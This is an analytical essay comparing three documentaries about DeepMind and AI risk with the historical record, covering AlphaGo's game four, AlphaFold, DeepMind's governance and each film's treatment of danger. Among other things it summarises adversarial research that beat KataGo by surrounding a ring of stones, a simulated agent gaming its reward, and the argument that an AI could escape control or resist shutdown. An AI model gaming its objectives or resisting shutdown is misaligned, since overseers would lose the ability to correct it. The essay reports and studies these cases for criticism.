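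In the same scene, somebody argues that AlphaGo cannot really have been winning before move 78, because otherwise it would have had the right replies. But a player can misplay a winning position, and strong players later found replies that would have kept AlphaGo ahead. Lee's move was a wonderful practical try against an opponent with a blind spot, which is slightly different from "God's play", as another professional called it.

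### What became of the blind spot

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not look for more faults of this kind in it, but they could test KataGo, a free program built on similar principles and much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using more than a million games against a fixed copy of it. Although human amateurs could beat this opponent, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until the stones could no longer be saved.

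Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways of repairing such programs, including training them against the attack, but newly trained opponents still beat each repaired program.

This is very close to what the DeepMind engineer described in London before the match, a program that is generally superhuman but can mistake a dead group for a living one. We cannot know whether AlphaGo had this particular fault, but the later work makes game four look less like a miracle and more like an early example of a common weakness in Go programs. Kohs could not have known this in 2017, but he had the engineer's explanation on film. He used it to build suspense before the match and did not return to it.

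Top players without such a trick have fallen well behind the best programs. Kang (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수*, reported from Seoul that Shin Jin-seo, the world's highest-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin began each game with a handicap of two stones already on the board. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap. It also leaves out Pelrine, who had won far more games without one, though only informally.

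### The closing lesson

Near the end of the film, a speaker says that Move 37 "begat Move 78", which gave Lee a new attitude. The speaker says that playing the machine expanded Lee's humanness, and hopes that similar technology will do the same for everybody. The Science & Film reviewer thought that Kohs seemed to accept this idea.

The film's conclusion is one that DeepMind had published more than a year before the premiere. The company's statement of March 2016 described the result as a human achievement in which Lee and the AlphaGo team had pushed each other towards new ideas, to everyone's eventual benefit. Kohs may have reached the same view independently after weeks with the people involved.

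There is some evidence that human players benefited from Go programs. Fan rose from 633rd in the world to around 300th in the months after he began playing AlphaGo, and professionals have since learned a good deal from such programs. Lee says on camera that the match reminded him why he plays. It is more doubtful that AlphaGo's move 37 led to Lee's move 78, because Fan gives a simpler explanation in the same film, that Lee won when he stopped adapting to the machine and played his own game.

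Lee's later actions and remarks don't fit the lesson well, and he seems neither bitter nor grateful. He retired in November 2019, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. According to Yeon's *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (2026), Lee, by then a professor, told a conference in August 2026 that he too had lost his job to AI and that there was no need to panic.

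The full film went up on YouTube in March 2020, four months after Lee retired, with its hopeful ending unchanged. One commenter there called the retirement the saddest thing about the story and wondered why nobody mentioned it.

### How the film handles danger

The film briefly features two people known for warning about human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a machine much cleverer than people might escape human control. The astronomer Martin Rees co-founded a research centre at Cambridge on existential risk. Neither sets out Bostrom's argument in the film.

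The main discussion of danger comes just after game two, when Lee has lost twice and a reporter has described a heavy sadness over the whole floor. It takes up about 260 words, or roughly two minutes of a 90-minute film. Speakers complain that every conversation about risk comes with a picture of the Terminator, and one says that today's AI is closer to a smart washing machine. Another grants that developers might one day cross a threshold into danger without noticing, but says the "good news" is that people are already thinking about it. Someone then suggests an industry working group on ethics, and the film moves on to game three.

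The washing machine was a fair comparison for 2016. Viewers learn that some serious people are worried and that others are dealing with the problem, but nobody in the film explains what lies beyond the threshold, why developers might not notice crossing it, or what a working group could do if they didn't. DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and others had founded such a group, the Partnership on AI, by the time the film came out.

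The control-room footage shows better than the interviews do that AlphaGo's own makers could not tell good play from a malfunction by watching it. In game four, the program wrongly rated its own position highly. In game five, the engineers spent much of the game afraid that it was misjudging the board again, but it won. One of them admits that "none of us know Go well enough to accurately judge" what it is doing. That mattered little in a board game with a referee and a clear result, but it could matter a great deal with a system that managed something important. Kohs leaves viewers to make that connection themselves.

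In October 2017 The Verge's review, *How will we face being defeated by machines?*, made a related objection. The film's last scene presents Lee's struggle as a model for how people should meet AI, by continuing to fight and learning something. The reviewer thought that we would be lucky to have a confrontation so neat and well defined, and that automation was more likely to reach people through star ratings they could not contest and algorithms they could not understand. I would add that Lee had agreed to the match, knew the rules and received $170,000 for five games, which are better terms than most people whose work AI changes will get.

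### Critics, and an earlier film from the loser's side

All ten reviews of *AlphaGo* that Rotten Tomatoes collected were favourable, and the film won prizes at festivals in Denver, Warsaw and Traverse City. The Verge's reviewer disliked the insistent music but found everyone's emotions authentic. Lake admired how Kohs used Lee's reactions to AlphaGo's moves to make a slow game exciting for people who cannot follow it. Jennie Kermode of Eye for Film considered the film historically important because Lee goes through an adjustment that she expected the rest of humanity to face in time.

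*Game Over: Kasparov and the Machine* (2003), directed by Vikram Jayanti, tells a similar story but sides with the human player rather than the machine's makers. Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 rematch with IBM's Deep Blue, lost the second after the computer avoided a trap that most programs fell for, and eventually lost the match. He suspected that a human player had helped the machine. Jayanti keeps returning to the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a man hidden inside, and implies that IBM staged the victory to raise its market value. Several critics complained that he offered no evidence and was biased towards Kasparov.

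Kohs's film is a much better record than Jayanti's. His footage of engineers baffled by their own program is strong evidence that nobody was secretly choosing its moves, and Jayanti had nothing comparable from IBM. But Jayanti sensibly asked what IBM stood to gain from its match, even if he answered the question badly. Google also gained a great deal of publicity in Seoul, and Kohs shows the crowds and front pages without asking what they were worth to the company.

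### Do later retellings follow the film?

To show that the film shaped public memory, we need details in later accounts that people could not easily have found elsewhere. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 doesn't qualify, because DeepMind published it within days of the match, and neither does Lee's absence from the board, which the live broadcast showed. Even the sadness is hard to trace to Kohs, because Cade Metz, who covered the match for *Wired*, also appears in the film and is therefore a source for both the film and the press coverage.

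The number of training games is a more useful clue to whether a writer relied on the film. A speaker in the film says that AlphaGo began with 100,000 games by strong amateurs, while DeepMind's paper gives 160,000. The philosopher Carissa Véliz repeats the film's figure in Practical Ethics' *A Sad Victory* (2019), which she wrote soon after watching the film. Lake had also seen it but gave the paper's figure, probably because he knew the research. Hassabis may have used the rounder number in talks as well, so a writer who gives it did not necessarily get it from the film.

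In lecture notes from November 2026, Dean links to the film's Move 37 scene and quotes an engineer's remark from the film that AlphaGo is "really a very, very simple program". But Dean relies on DeepMind's paper to explain how the program works.

The tenth-anniversary articles, by contrast, do not seem to draw on the film. Hassabis (2026) opens *From games to biology and beyond* with Move 37 as the "single creative play" that revealed AI's potential, which he could have written without Kohs's film. On the day of the game, Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) had credited the program with "a number of creative moves", and within days DeepMind's statement had singled out Move 37, long before the film came out. In an anniversary feature by Fast Company Middle East (2026), Hassabis calls Go "the Mount Everest of game AI", a phrase that does not come from the film either.

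Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, made for a 2019 exhibition at London's Barbican Centre, illustrates statements by Hassabis and Fan with scenes from the film. In it, Hassabis says that the final version of AlphaGo learned from scratch by playing itself. That describes AlphaGo Zero, a later program. The version that beat Lee started from human games, as the film correctly explains.

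Media and the Machine's *The 10 Best AI Documentaries* misdescribes the film's account of Move 37. It says the move made Lee walk out of the room, and that he then regrouped and won the next game. In the film, Lee is already outside when AlphaGo plays the move, and he loses that game and the next one.

Schools may have spread the film's version of events more faithfully. AI4K12, an American project on teaching AI to children, lists the film as a resource for high school and above, but the listing does not show how many classes watched it or what students remembered.

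The best evidence that the film had an effect is Véliz's account of how it made her feel. She already knew the result from reading the news in 2016, which had impressed her without making her excited, fearful or sad. The film left her astonished at how sad almost everyone looked, including the winners, and wondering whether their sadness was a kind of warning.

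## The Thinking Game compared with DeepMind's history

*The Thinking Game* runs from Hassabis's childhood chess games to the autumn of 2023, a far longer period than *AlphaGo* covers, so Kohs had to leave out much more. The film's claims about AlphaFold, the main achievement, are accurate, with some qualifications that the people on screen mostly skip. The history of the company is less complete. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking legal independence from Google and failed while Kohs was filming, but nobody in the film mentions it.

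### The film in outline

The times below are approximate and come from the film's dialogue.

| Time | What the film shows | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | An assistant called Alpha answers questions about what a camera shows it | Not stated |
| 2:00 | Hassabis calls AGI his life's goal | Not stated |
| 2:45 | News reports of the first global AI safety summit | November 2023 |
| 6:15 | The investor Peter Thiel backs DeepMind | About 2010 |
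| 8:05 | A speaker compares the founding team to the Manhattan Project | 2010–12 |
| 8:40 | The staff hear that Elon Musk has invested | About 2012 |
| 9:20 | A program learns to play Atari video games | 2012–15 |
| 13:25 | Google buys DeepMind | January 2014 |
| 15:00 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol, then Ke Jie | 2016 and 2017 |
| 22:30 | Hassabis plays chess as a child | 1980s |
| 31:00 | AlphaStar plays StarCraft II; first discussion of danger | 2018–19 |
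| 38:00 | Hassabis designs video games, then goes to Cambridge | 1990s |
| 47:50 | AlphaFold enters its first contest | 2018 |
| 59:00 | Researchers talk about AGI; second discussion of danger | Partly 2023 |
| 67:15 | AlphaFold enters its second contest; DeepMind releases the results | 2019–22 |
| 77:40 | Hassabis looks ahead to AGI | About 2023 |

Kohs twice interrupts the story of the research to show Hassabis's early life, and each time the memory leads into the next project. At about twelve, Hassabis played a former Danish champion for ten hours in Liechtenstein and resigned a drawn position because he was exhausted. He remembers wondering whether the 300 brains in that hall could have solved cancer if somebody had plugged them into one system. The next scene is about filling DeepMind with brilliant scientists. Later, a Cambridge friend talks obsessively about protein folding, and Kohs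 cuts to DeepMind's attempt on the problem two decades afterwards. These memories make a company with three founders, a large staff and a very rich owner look like something one boy planned, although they may well be accurate.

### The games

DeepMind's early method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that raise it. Kohs explains this well with the tennis game Pong. The program saw only the pixels and the score, and for a long time it could not return the ball. One speaker says that three months after it won its first game, no human could beat it.

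DeepMind then moved on to about 50 Atari games. A speaker in the film overstates how well the program did, recalling that it could take a game it had never seen and reach human level or better. In the results DeepMind published in 2015, the program reached three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games and hardly scored at all on a few of the others. It took DeepMind until 2020 to build a program that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.

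Another speaker says that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, "doesn't have any rules". Its programmers gave it the rules of each game, and it learned to play well on its own. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned without being given the rules. The speaker may have meant rules of strategy, which would be correct, but a viewer new to the subject could not tell.

The Thinking Game leaves out more of the match against Lee Sedol. After Move 37, viewers hear that Lee has resigned, and newsreaders announce that the computer has won. Lee won the fourth game, which gave Kohs some of the best material in his earlier film, but nobody mentions it here, so AlphaGo seems to have no weaknesses.

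Kohs includes a defeat at StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players cannot see most of what an opponent is doing. A commentator announces that DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, has won all ten of its games against professionals. Then Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, beats it live in London. The film does not explain that AlphaStar had an advantage in the ten wins, which makes them less impressive than they sound. It could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to keep moving a camera around it. The version that lost had to move the camera too. Kohs also leaves out that a later version reached the game's top league that October under fairer conditions, so his omissions do not all favour DeepMind.

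### Ke Jie and the "Sputnik moment"

In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. It won all three games, though nobody in the film gives the score. A speaker, almost certainly Google's former executive chairman Eric Schmidt, recalls that Ke was not doing well about halfway through the first game, and that the Chinese government ordered the feed cut "at a critical moment".

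The government did restrict the broadcast, but Schmidt's timing is doubtful. The Guardian reported that week on a leaked instruction, published by China Digital Times, that told websites not to carry the match live in any form and to withdraw any broadcast they had already advertised. Such an order makes most sense before the first move, though some broadcaster may have received it late and stopped in the middle of the game, so Schmidt could be remembering a real event. In his version, the authorities seem to have acted because their champion was losing, but they may equally have disliked giving days of publicity to Google, which had clashed with Beijing over censorship and withdrawn its search engine from mainland China in 2010.

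The film then cuts to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, whose launch in 1957 frightened the United States into spending heavily on science. A speaker says AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment and "launched an AI space race". The investor Kai-Fu Lee had popularised this comparison in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). It has some basis, since China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, two months after Wuzhen.

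But governments do not usually write national plans in two months. Chinese ministries had issued a three-year programme for AI in May 2016, and the premier had included AI in the government's annual work report in March 2017. The match against Lee Sedol came before both and might have influenced them, so the claim is stronger for AlphaGo in general than for the game with the interrupted broadcast. That game probably made an existing policy more urgent.

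The film omits another race that Google's purchase of DeepMind helped to start. Musk has often said that he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because he did not trust Google with this technology. In the film he appears only as a new investor who wants to die on Mars, "but not on impact". Viewers hear a good deal about China as a competitor but nothing about OpenAI, which later upset DeepMind's plans far more.

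### What AlphaFold solved

CASP, the protein contest in the film, takes place every two years. The organisers give teams the amino acid sequences of about 100 proteins, and assessors compare the predicted shapes with measured ones that are still unpublished. Nobody can look up the answers, so CASP is a much better test than examples a company picks itself.

One speaker explains that a score above 90 would count as a solution, but not what the 90 measures. CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as they can. They then count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and take the average:

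GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. A prediction that puts 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8 would score 82. Experiments have errors too, and a prediction scoring above about 90 differs from an experimental result about as much as two experimental results differ from each other.

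In 2018 AlphaFold gave the most accurate prediction for 25 of the 43 proteins in the hardest category. Its typical score on those proteins was a little under 60, which was far better than its rivals' scores but too low for the predictions to be much use to biologists. Kohs acknowledges this in the film. A team member says they were the best in the world "at a problem the world's not good at", and an outside scientist explains that the predictions were no help with practical questions.

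The team rebuilt the system, and in 2020 its median score was 92.4 across all the proteins and 87 in the hardest category. Nobody in the film says these figures, although Kohs had introduced the threshold of 90 twenty minutes earlier. John Jumper, who led the team, reads out an email of congratulation from John Moult, the biologist who co-founded CASP. Then a speaker says that "after half a century, we finally have a solution". Moult was slightly more careful in *Nature* at the time, and called the problem solved "in some sense".

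AlphaFold works partly by comparing a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. The network combines many such clues with what it has learned from known structures to predict each atom's position. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) put the number of known structures at about 150,000 and say that finding them took several decades and very expensive equipment. The speakers in Kohs's film credit the experimenters who did this work.

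"Solved" is a fair word for predicting the shape of most single proteins, but the 2020 system produced what Hassabis and Manyika call a "static snapshot". Biologists also want to know how proteins move, change shape and attach to other molecules, which DeepMind mostly left to a later version, AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold also does not show how a chain of amino acids folds into its final shape, which many scientists consider part of "the folding problem". Some proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape. When Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who appears in the film, and her DeepMind colleagues applied the system to human proteins in 2021, it made confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids.

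A team member in the film says they have gone from a day or two per protein to "hundreds of thousands a second", a figure that must be wrong or refer to something else. At that speed, AlphaFold could have predicted 200 million structures in about half an hour. A colleague later says the team could handle one or two billion sequences in a month, which is a few hundred a second. DeepMind actually took about a year to predict the 200 million structures, an average of roughly six a second, though even that speed would have astonished a biologist in 2018.

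Kohs also compresses the timeline of the release. Viewers first hear that DeepMind gave the world 200 million structures, then watch the staff count users on launch day. That scene almost certainly shows the first release, in July 2021, which contained about 350,000 structures. The 200 million followed a year later.

A speaker in the film calls the structures "gifts to humanity", which is reasonable because anyone can use them for free. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, also set up a business, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021 to find drugs with this technology, and Hassabis runs it. DeepMind was also less open with AlphaFold 3. When it published the model in May 2024, a month before the film's premiere, it withheld the code, and hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later.

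The Nobel Prize was awarded too late for the film to cover it. Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, for designing new proteins, and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half. Apple TV's description of the film now credits AlphaFold with the prize and leaves out Baker. He has a small, unacknowledged part in the story, because his laboratory helped create Foldit, the protein-folding game that DeepMind's researchers try in the film before they turn to machine learning.

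### What the history of the company leaves out

Hassabis recalls about fourteen minutes into the film that DeepMind could join Google and still "run independently in London", doing pure research without dealing with products. This was broadly true for the first few years, but the founders also wanted legal independence. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, so they negotiated with Google for years over a separate structure. One of the ideas was to use the legal form of a non-profit. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told the staff in April 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal the following month.

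In the film's chronology, that date falls between the contest victory at 74 minutes and the launch at 76. Kohs was still filming at DeepMind. He might not have known about the talks at the time, but he had three years after Olson's article to ask about them.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, after ChatGPT took Google by surprise. The combined laboratory builds Gemini, the models behind Google's own chatbot. The film opens with news reports from November 2023, when DeepMind had already been making products for months, but nobody in it mentions the merger. A viewer who hears Hassabis describe a culture without products can't tell from the film that this culture had ended.

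Nobody in the film mentions the ethics board either. Google agreed to set one up when it bought DeepMind, and both companies later refused to say who sat on it. The film discusses at several points who should decide how to use this technology, which was supposedly the board's job.

The Thinking Game omits DeepMind's use of patient records, which led to a clearer official finding of wrongdoing than any other missing episode. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), began sharing records with DeepMind for an app that would alert doctors to kidney injury. The records covered about 1.6 million people, most of whom did not know they were being shared. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the rules on patient data were. The affair is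 relevant because the film repeatedly presents medicine as a reason to trust this research, and this is the best-documented example of DeepMind's dealings with patients. Kohs could still argue that the app did not use AI and so did not belong in a film about AGI.

Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, is also absent. He does not appear in the long cast list in BiosAgenda, a Dutch cinema guide, even among the people in archive footage. He led the health work, pressed for outside oversight and took part in the negotiations with Google, so a director who left out those subjects would have had less reason to include him. After a period of leave, he left DeepMind for a policy job at Google at the end of 2019, and he became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business three months before the premiere. Late in the film, Hassabis speaks of what "Shane and I" have known for more than twenty years, and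 a viewer new to the subject would conclude that DeepMind had two founders.

Language models appear in the film but are hard to recognise. AlphaStar's developers mention that they adapted next-word prediction to predict the next StarCraft move. The assistant Alpha chats about paintings, chess and Einstein, and a researcher says that a system trained on everything people have put on the internet "might just work" as a route to AGI. Nobody in the film explains that this approach had overtaken the one shown in the rest of it, in which agents learn by playing in simulated worlds, or that OpenAI had turned it into a product faster than DeepMind.

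Most of these omissions concern disputes over who controls DeepMind or its data, a subject the film leaves out almost completely. Kohs did have only 83 minutes, and negotiations between lawyers give a director little to film. The fight for independence would have made Hassabis look rather good, as a founder who tried to limit his owner's power, but not Google, which reportedly paid for the film. It is not publicly known whether Kohs tried to film any of this, or whether Google would have let him.

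### The safety passages

Kohs gives about six minutes of *The Thinking Game* to the dangers of AI, in two blocks. That is three times as long as he gave them in *AlphaGo*, and about a third of the time he gives AlphaFold.

The first block begins at 34:15, during the live StarCraft match. A DeepMind employee says that people who grew up with games may not notice how military this one looks to everyone else. Another speaker, whom City AM's *This future of AI is examined in this exciting new movie* identifies as the journalist Kenneth Cukier, says that nobody can look at gunpowder "and only make a firecracker". Others bring up surveillance and wars too fast for humans to follow. Then somebody takes less than ten seconds to ask how people can keep power forever over something much more powerful than they are, and nobody answers. The speaker is probably Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist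 who has asked the question in much the same words for years.

Hassabis speaks for most of the rest. An interviewer asks about Google's promise, made when it bought DeepMind, to keep the technology away from military surveillance. Hassabis confirms it and says that technology is neutral, but that he personally thinks autonomous weapons are a very bad idea. Another speaker compares him to Oppenheimer. He replies, in effect, that Oppenheimer and his colleagues got caught up in the excitement and thought about morals too late, and that scientists should first study a powerful technology under controlled conditions. Between these remarks Kohs keeps returning to the match, so the audience hears about machines that people may be unable to control while watching a person play against one. MaNa wins a few seconds after the last remark.

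The second block, from about 64:30, is broader. Speakers ask whose happiness an AI should serve, who will lose their jobs and how governments will cope. Protesters shout "Pause AI!" for about two seconds. A speaker says that AGI is coming whether DeepMind builds it or not, and worries that humanity is getting worse at the global coordination AGI will require. Another, again probably Russell, imagines an email announcing that a superior alien civilisation is on its way. He says governments would hold emergency meetings and rush to prepare.

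This is the most alarming moment in the film. Thirty seconds later Hassabis tells the protein team to "double down and go as fast as possible". The protesters date from 2023, but the protein team got its instructions after the 2018 contest, so Kohs has put a triumph from 2020 after fears that mostly came later. DeepMind could hurry to predict proteins and still be careful about AGI, but the film never shows anybody there being careful about AGI. It moves straight from a question about control to a success in biology that does not answer it.

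The speakers don't describe any DeepMind system harming anybody, or the laboratory delaying or cancelling anything because it was dangerous. The only specific safeguard they mention is Google's promise. The interviewer does not ask who would enforce it, and City AM's reviewer thought Hassabis somewhat too trusting of his benefactors on this point. On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge, made in 2018, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis was one of the two executives who signed the announcement. The film went on sale online three days later with the exchange about the promise still in it. The 2018 pledge was separate from the terms of the sale of DeepMind, and it is not public whether those terms still bind Google.

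No employee openly disagrees with the company in the film. The closest anyone comes is asking in a meeting why the developers make these systems so humanlike when that may exploit "a human vulnerability". A colleague responds by talking about training data. Kohs could have found stronger dissent. In May 2024 almost 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to stop working with military organisations, though *TIME* didn't make it public until August, after the premiere.

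The film illustrates one safety problem very well, though Kohs plays it as comedy. Researchers reward a simulated figure for standing up and moving, and it learns to walk backwards because that scores well enough. "It's still a bit drunk", one of them says. The program satisfied the scoring rule without doing what the developers wanted. This is harmless in a simulated body, but the argument for existential risk starts from the same kind of gap between the goal developers intend and the one they specify. DeepMind's own safety researchers had collected dozens of such cases and published a discussion of them in 2020. Kohs does not interview them about this work, although it was a concrete achievement that the laboratory could have been proud to show.

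Nobody in the film mentions human extinction either, and the founders are milder about AI risk in it than they have been elsewhere. Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century" in a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong. In May 2023 he and Hassabis both signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One sentence about that statement would have changed the tone of the second block, because viewers would have learned that Hassabis, the film's hero, thought his life's work might contribute to human extinction.

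### Responsibility as a quality of the founder

Much of the film can be read as treating responsibility as part of Hassabis's character, so that DeepMind is in safe hands because he is thoughtful. He says that he always feels the pressure of how AI gets built, rejects Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, and says near the end that anyone who wants to "steward that responsibly" must treat every moment as vital. The film presents the one concrete safeguard as something he obtained from Google.

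Other speakers, however, call for institutions, global coordination and control by societies, and at least one does so because good intentions inside DeepMind would not be enough. Kohs kept these remarks and gave one of the critics the last word in the second block, so he was not trying to tell viewers that they could leave everything to Hassabis.

The film gives little detail about the institutions that govern DeepMind's work. BiosAgenda's cast list includes DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, Helen King, and its head of governance, Thomas Lue. Either could have described on camera how the company reviews a risky project, but neither does. The film also omits the ethics board and the fight for independence. The audience sees a man with a conscience and hears a general wish for rules, but does not learn that DeepMind's founders had already tried to create some rules of their own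 and that Google had rejected the most ambitious of them.

### Reviewers

In March 2025 Leslie Felperin wrote in The Guardian that the film was competent, fluent and a good introduction to the subject, but sometimes felt like a "corporate video". Mansel Stimpson of Film Review Daily took nearly the opposite view, calling it "an honest account that never descends to being propagandist". The Reviews Hub called it a celebratory film with muted warnings, and City AM saw it as a tribute to innovation that still gave critics time. A reviewer for the South African newspaper Business Day, quoted by the Encounters documentary festival, thought Hassabis's own warnings deserved attention.

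Felperin and Stimpson disagree less than they seem to. Stimpson is right about the research, because Kohs shows the Pong program failing, the first AlphaFold disappointing biologists and the team wondering whether it was on a fool's errand. But Felperin's phrase is fair when it comes to the company's conflicts with its owner, regulators and staff, on which the film is about as informative as a corporate video would be.

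The most hostile review, in Next Best Picture, gave the film two out of ten and said that such documentaries "play like advertisements". The reviewer was right that critics of AI get very little time, but some other complaints rest on misunderstandings. The review quotes a line about how the tallest ladder is no use to someone going to the moon, and treats it as an empty reply to those critics. In the film, a scientist uses the line to admit that AlphaFold's first victory was not worth much. The reviewer also took Hassabis's remark about the pandemic as praise for chatbots, but Hassabis was talking about AI for scientific research.

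Friendly reviewers made a more important mistake about how AlphaFold relates to AGI. Stimpson wrote that the aim of AlphaFold was to create AGI "in its widest sense", and that Hassabis hoped AGI would predict how proteins fold. The mistake is easy to make because Kohs moves so often between the two subjects. AlphaFold is a specialised system that can only predict the shapes of molecules. Hassabis says in the film that its purpose was to be useful on the way to AGI, which is a different claim from Stimpson's. About half an hour before the team celebrates, he also says that Deep Blue, another specialised system, did not impress him much in 1997 because it "could only play chess".

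## The script of Do You Trust This Computer? and its predictions

*Do You Trust This Computer?* is best known for Elon Musk's warning of an "immortal dictator", a superintelligent machine that would rule for ever. Only about an eighth of the film concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than any person. Its speakers spend longer on personal data and political manipulation, and almost as long on war.

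The Film Collaborative, a non-profit that helps film-makers with distribution, has put the film's 35-page dialogue list online, including notes on pictures and music. After a montage of warnings and clips of killer machines, Paine turns to phones, search engines and the data they collect. He explains machine learning, then moves on to lost jobs, robotic surgery, machines that read emotions, and autonomous weapons. Next he covers superintelligence, a brain operation and consciousness. The last part covers a stock market crash, then Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data in political campaigns, and returns to superintelligence at the end.

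### Who speaks, and about what

This count covers 218 turns by 28 people whom the film-makers interviewed or followed. A turn is one entry under a speaker's name in the dialogue list, and a speaker who continues after a cut starts a new turn. The count excludes film clips, archive footage, passers-by, schoolchildren, a patient and a robot. Each turn is assigned one subject, judged from the surrounding scene when the turn itself is unclear.

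| Main subject | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and political manipulation | 41 | 19% |
| Superintelligence or loss of control | 28 | 13% |
| War | 26 | 12% |
| Medicine and surgery | 21 | 10% |
| Jobs | 10 | 5% |
| Everything else, such as how machines learn, robot companions and consciousness | 92 | 42% |

A broader count of superintelligence would add five turns about machines winning games and seven about merging people with computers, for a total of 40 turns, or 18%. These shares are rough because turns vary a lot in length. But the main discussion of superintelligence fills only about four of the 35 pages, which suggests the shares are roughly accurate.

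Jonathan Nolan, a screenwriter and co-creator of the robot drama *Westworld*, speaks most often, with 28 turns. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, has 21, a doctor named Brian Herman has 16, and Sean Gourley, who runs an AI company, has 14. Musk is fifth with 13. Even on superintelligence, Russell speaks more often than Musk, by seven turns to six.

Musk has the last spoken line, however, the one about the dictator, which GeekWire called the "money quote". He also told his 21 million Twitter followers that nothing would affect humanity's future more than "digital super-intelligence", as Brown reported in *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*. Fortune's article on the film, Ducharme's *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (2018), was mainly about Musk too. Anyone who read only the coverage would have expected a film about superintelligence.

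### How Paine stages the danger

The first clip after the title shows a machine crushing a human skull in *Terminator 2*. Nolan then complains that Hollywood has managed to "inoculate the general public" against the idea of machines taking over. He says film-makers have cried wolf so often that the danger now feels like science fiction. Paine illustrates this with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, and uses clips from at least seven science fiction films in all. If Nolan is right, these clips may well make viewers take the danger less seriously.

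Peter Singer, a writer on warfare, defends using fiction to predict technology. Before the First World War, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote a story about submarines blockading civilian shipping. The Royal Navy laughed at it, but it came true. This is a good example of experts lacking imagination, but nobody in the film mentions the many stories about technology that never came true.

The notes in the dialogue list are unusually explicit about the intended effects. One note describes a shot only as "Scary drones", and a later one calls for a "Big dramatic moment as we turn toward the ending". Another adds a pause after one of Musk's claims "to give Elon a breath".

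Paine puts the benefits and the warnings close together. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who has lost several relatives in car accidents, says that automation could prevent almost all such deaths, but later speakers discuss driverless cars as a threat to jobs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil promises an end to ageing, and Russell follows by recalling when he began to find such optimism naive. The longest case for AI, just after pictures of a failing power grid, is a scene in which Herman struggles to place a coil in a patient's aneurysm and decides to stop because of the risk. He reflects that his feelings for her had affected his judgement and says, "I want to be AI in this case."

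The quick cutting also blurs some facts. Just after a passage on DeepMind, the blogger Tim Urban says that "it's" the best poker player in the world and the best Go player, but these were two different programs, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the poker one. Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* credits DeepMind with both. The reviewer also repeats Musk's claim that DeepMind's AI had administrator-level access to Google's servers. DeepMind had built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, which is very different from access to everybody's data. Musk also says that DeepMind could already beat all the original Atari games, which was not true until 2020.

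A scene on weapons seems to treat two open letters as one. It includes July 2015 news reports of a call to ban autonomous weapons, and then the physicist Max Tegmark describes "this open letter" as a call for researchers to aim for beneficial intelligence, which was the theme of a different letter, from January 2015.

### Argument or assertion

The speakers outline an argument that machines could escape control. At a dinner held by the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, Russell says that people owe everything they have to their intelligence, not to teeth or claws. A much cleverer machine would presumably have the same advantage over people. The victories at Atari, Go and poker serve as evidence that machines keep overtaking people.

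Russell uses a story from 1933 to answer people who think superintelligence is too distant to worry about. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard, annoyed by the remark, soon worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. The story is an example of a leading expert being badly wrong about what is impossible, but we can't use it to judge how close any other breakthrough is.

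The central step of the argument is an explanation, about 100 words long, of why a machine might do great harm without malice. Russell imagines giving a machine the goal of curing cancer, then discovering that its method conflicts with other things people care about. Musk adds that road builders destroy an anthill without hating the ants.

The film's speakers give some support for the claim that people could lose control of AI, but they leave out one of the most important steps in the argument, which is why people could not switch it off. Nobody mentions that a system might resist shutdown to protect its goal. Gourley says only that a system distributed across the planet and the solar system would be hard to unplug, but no such system existed.

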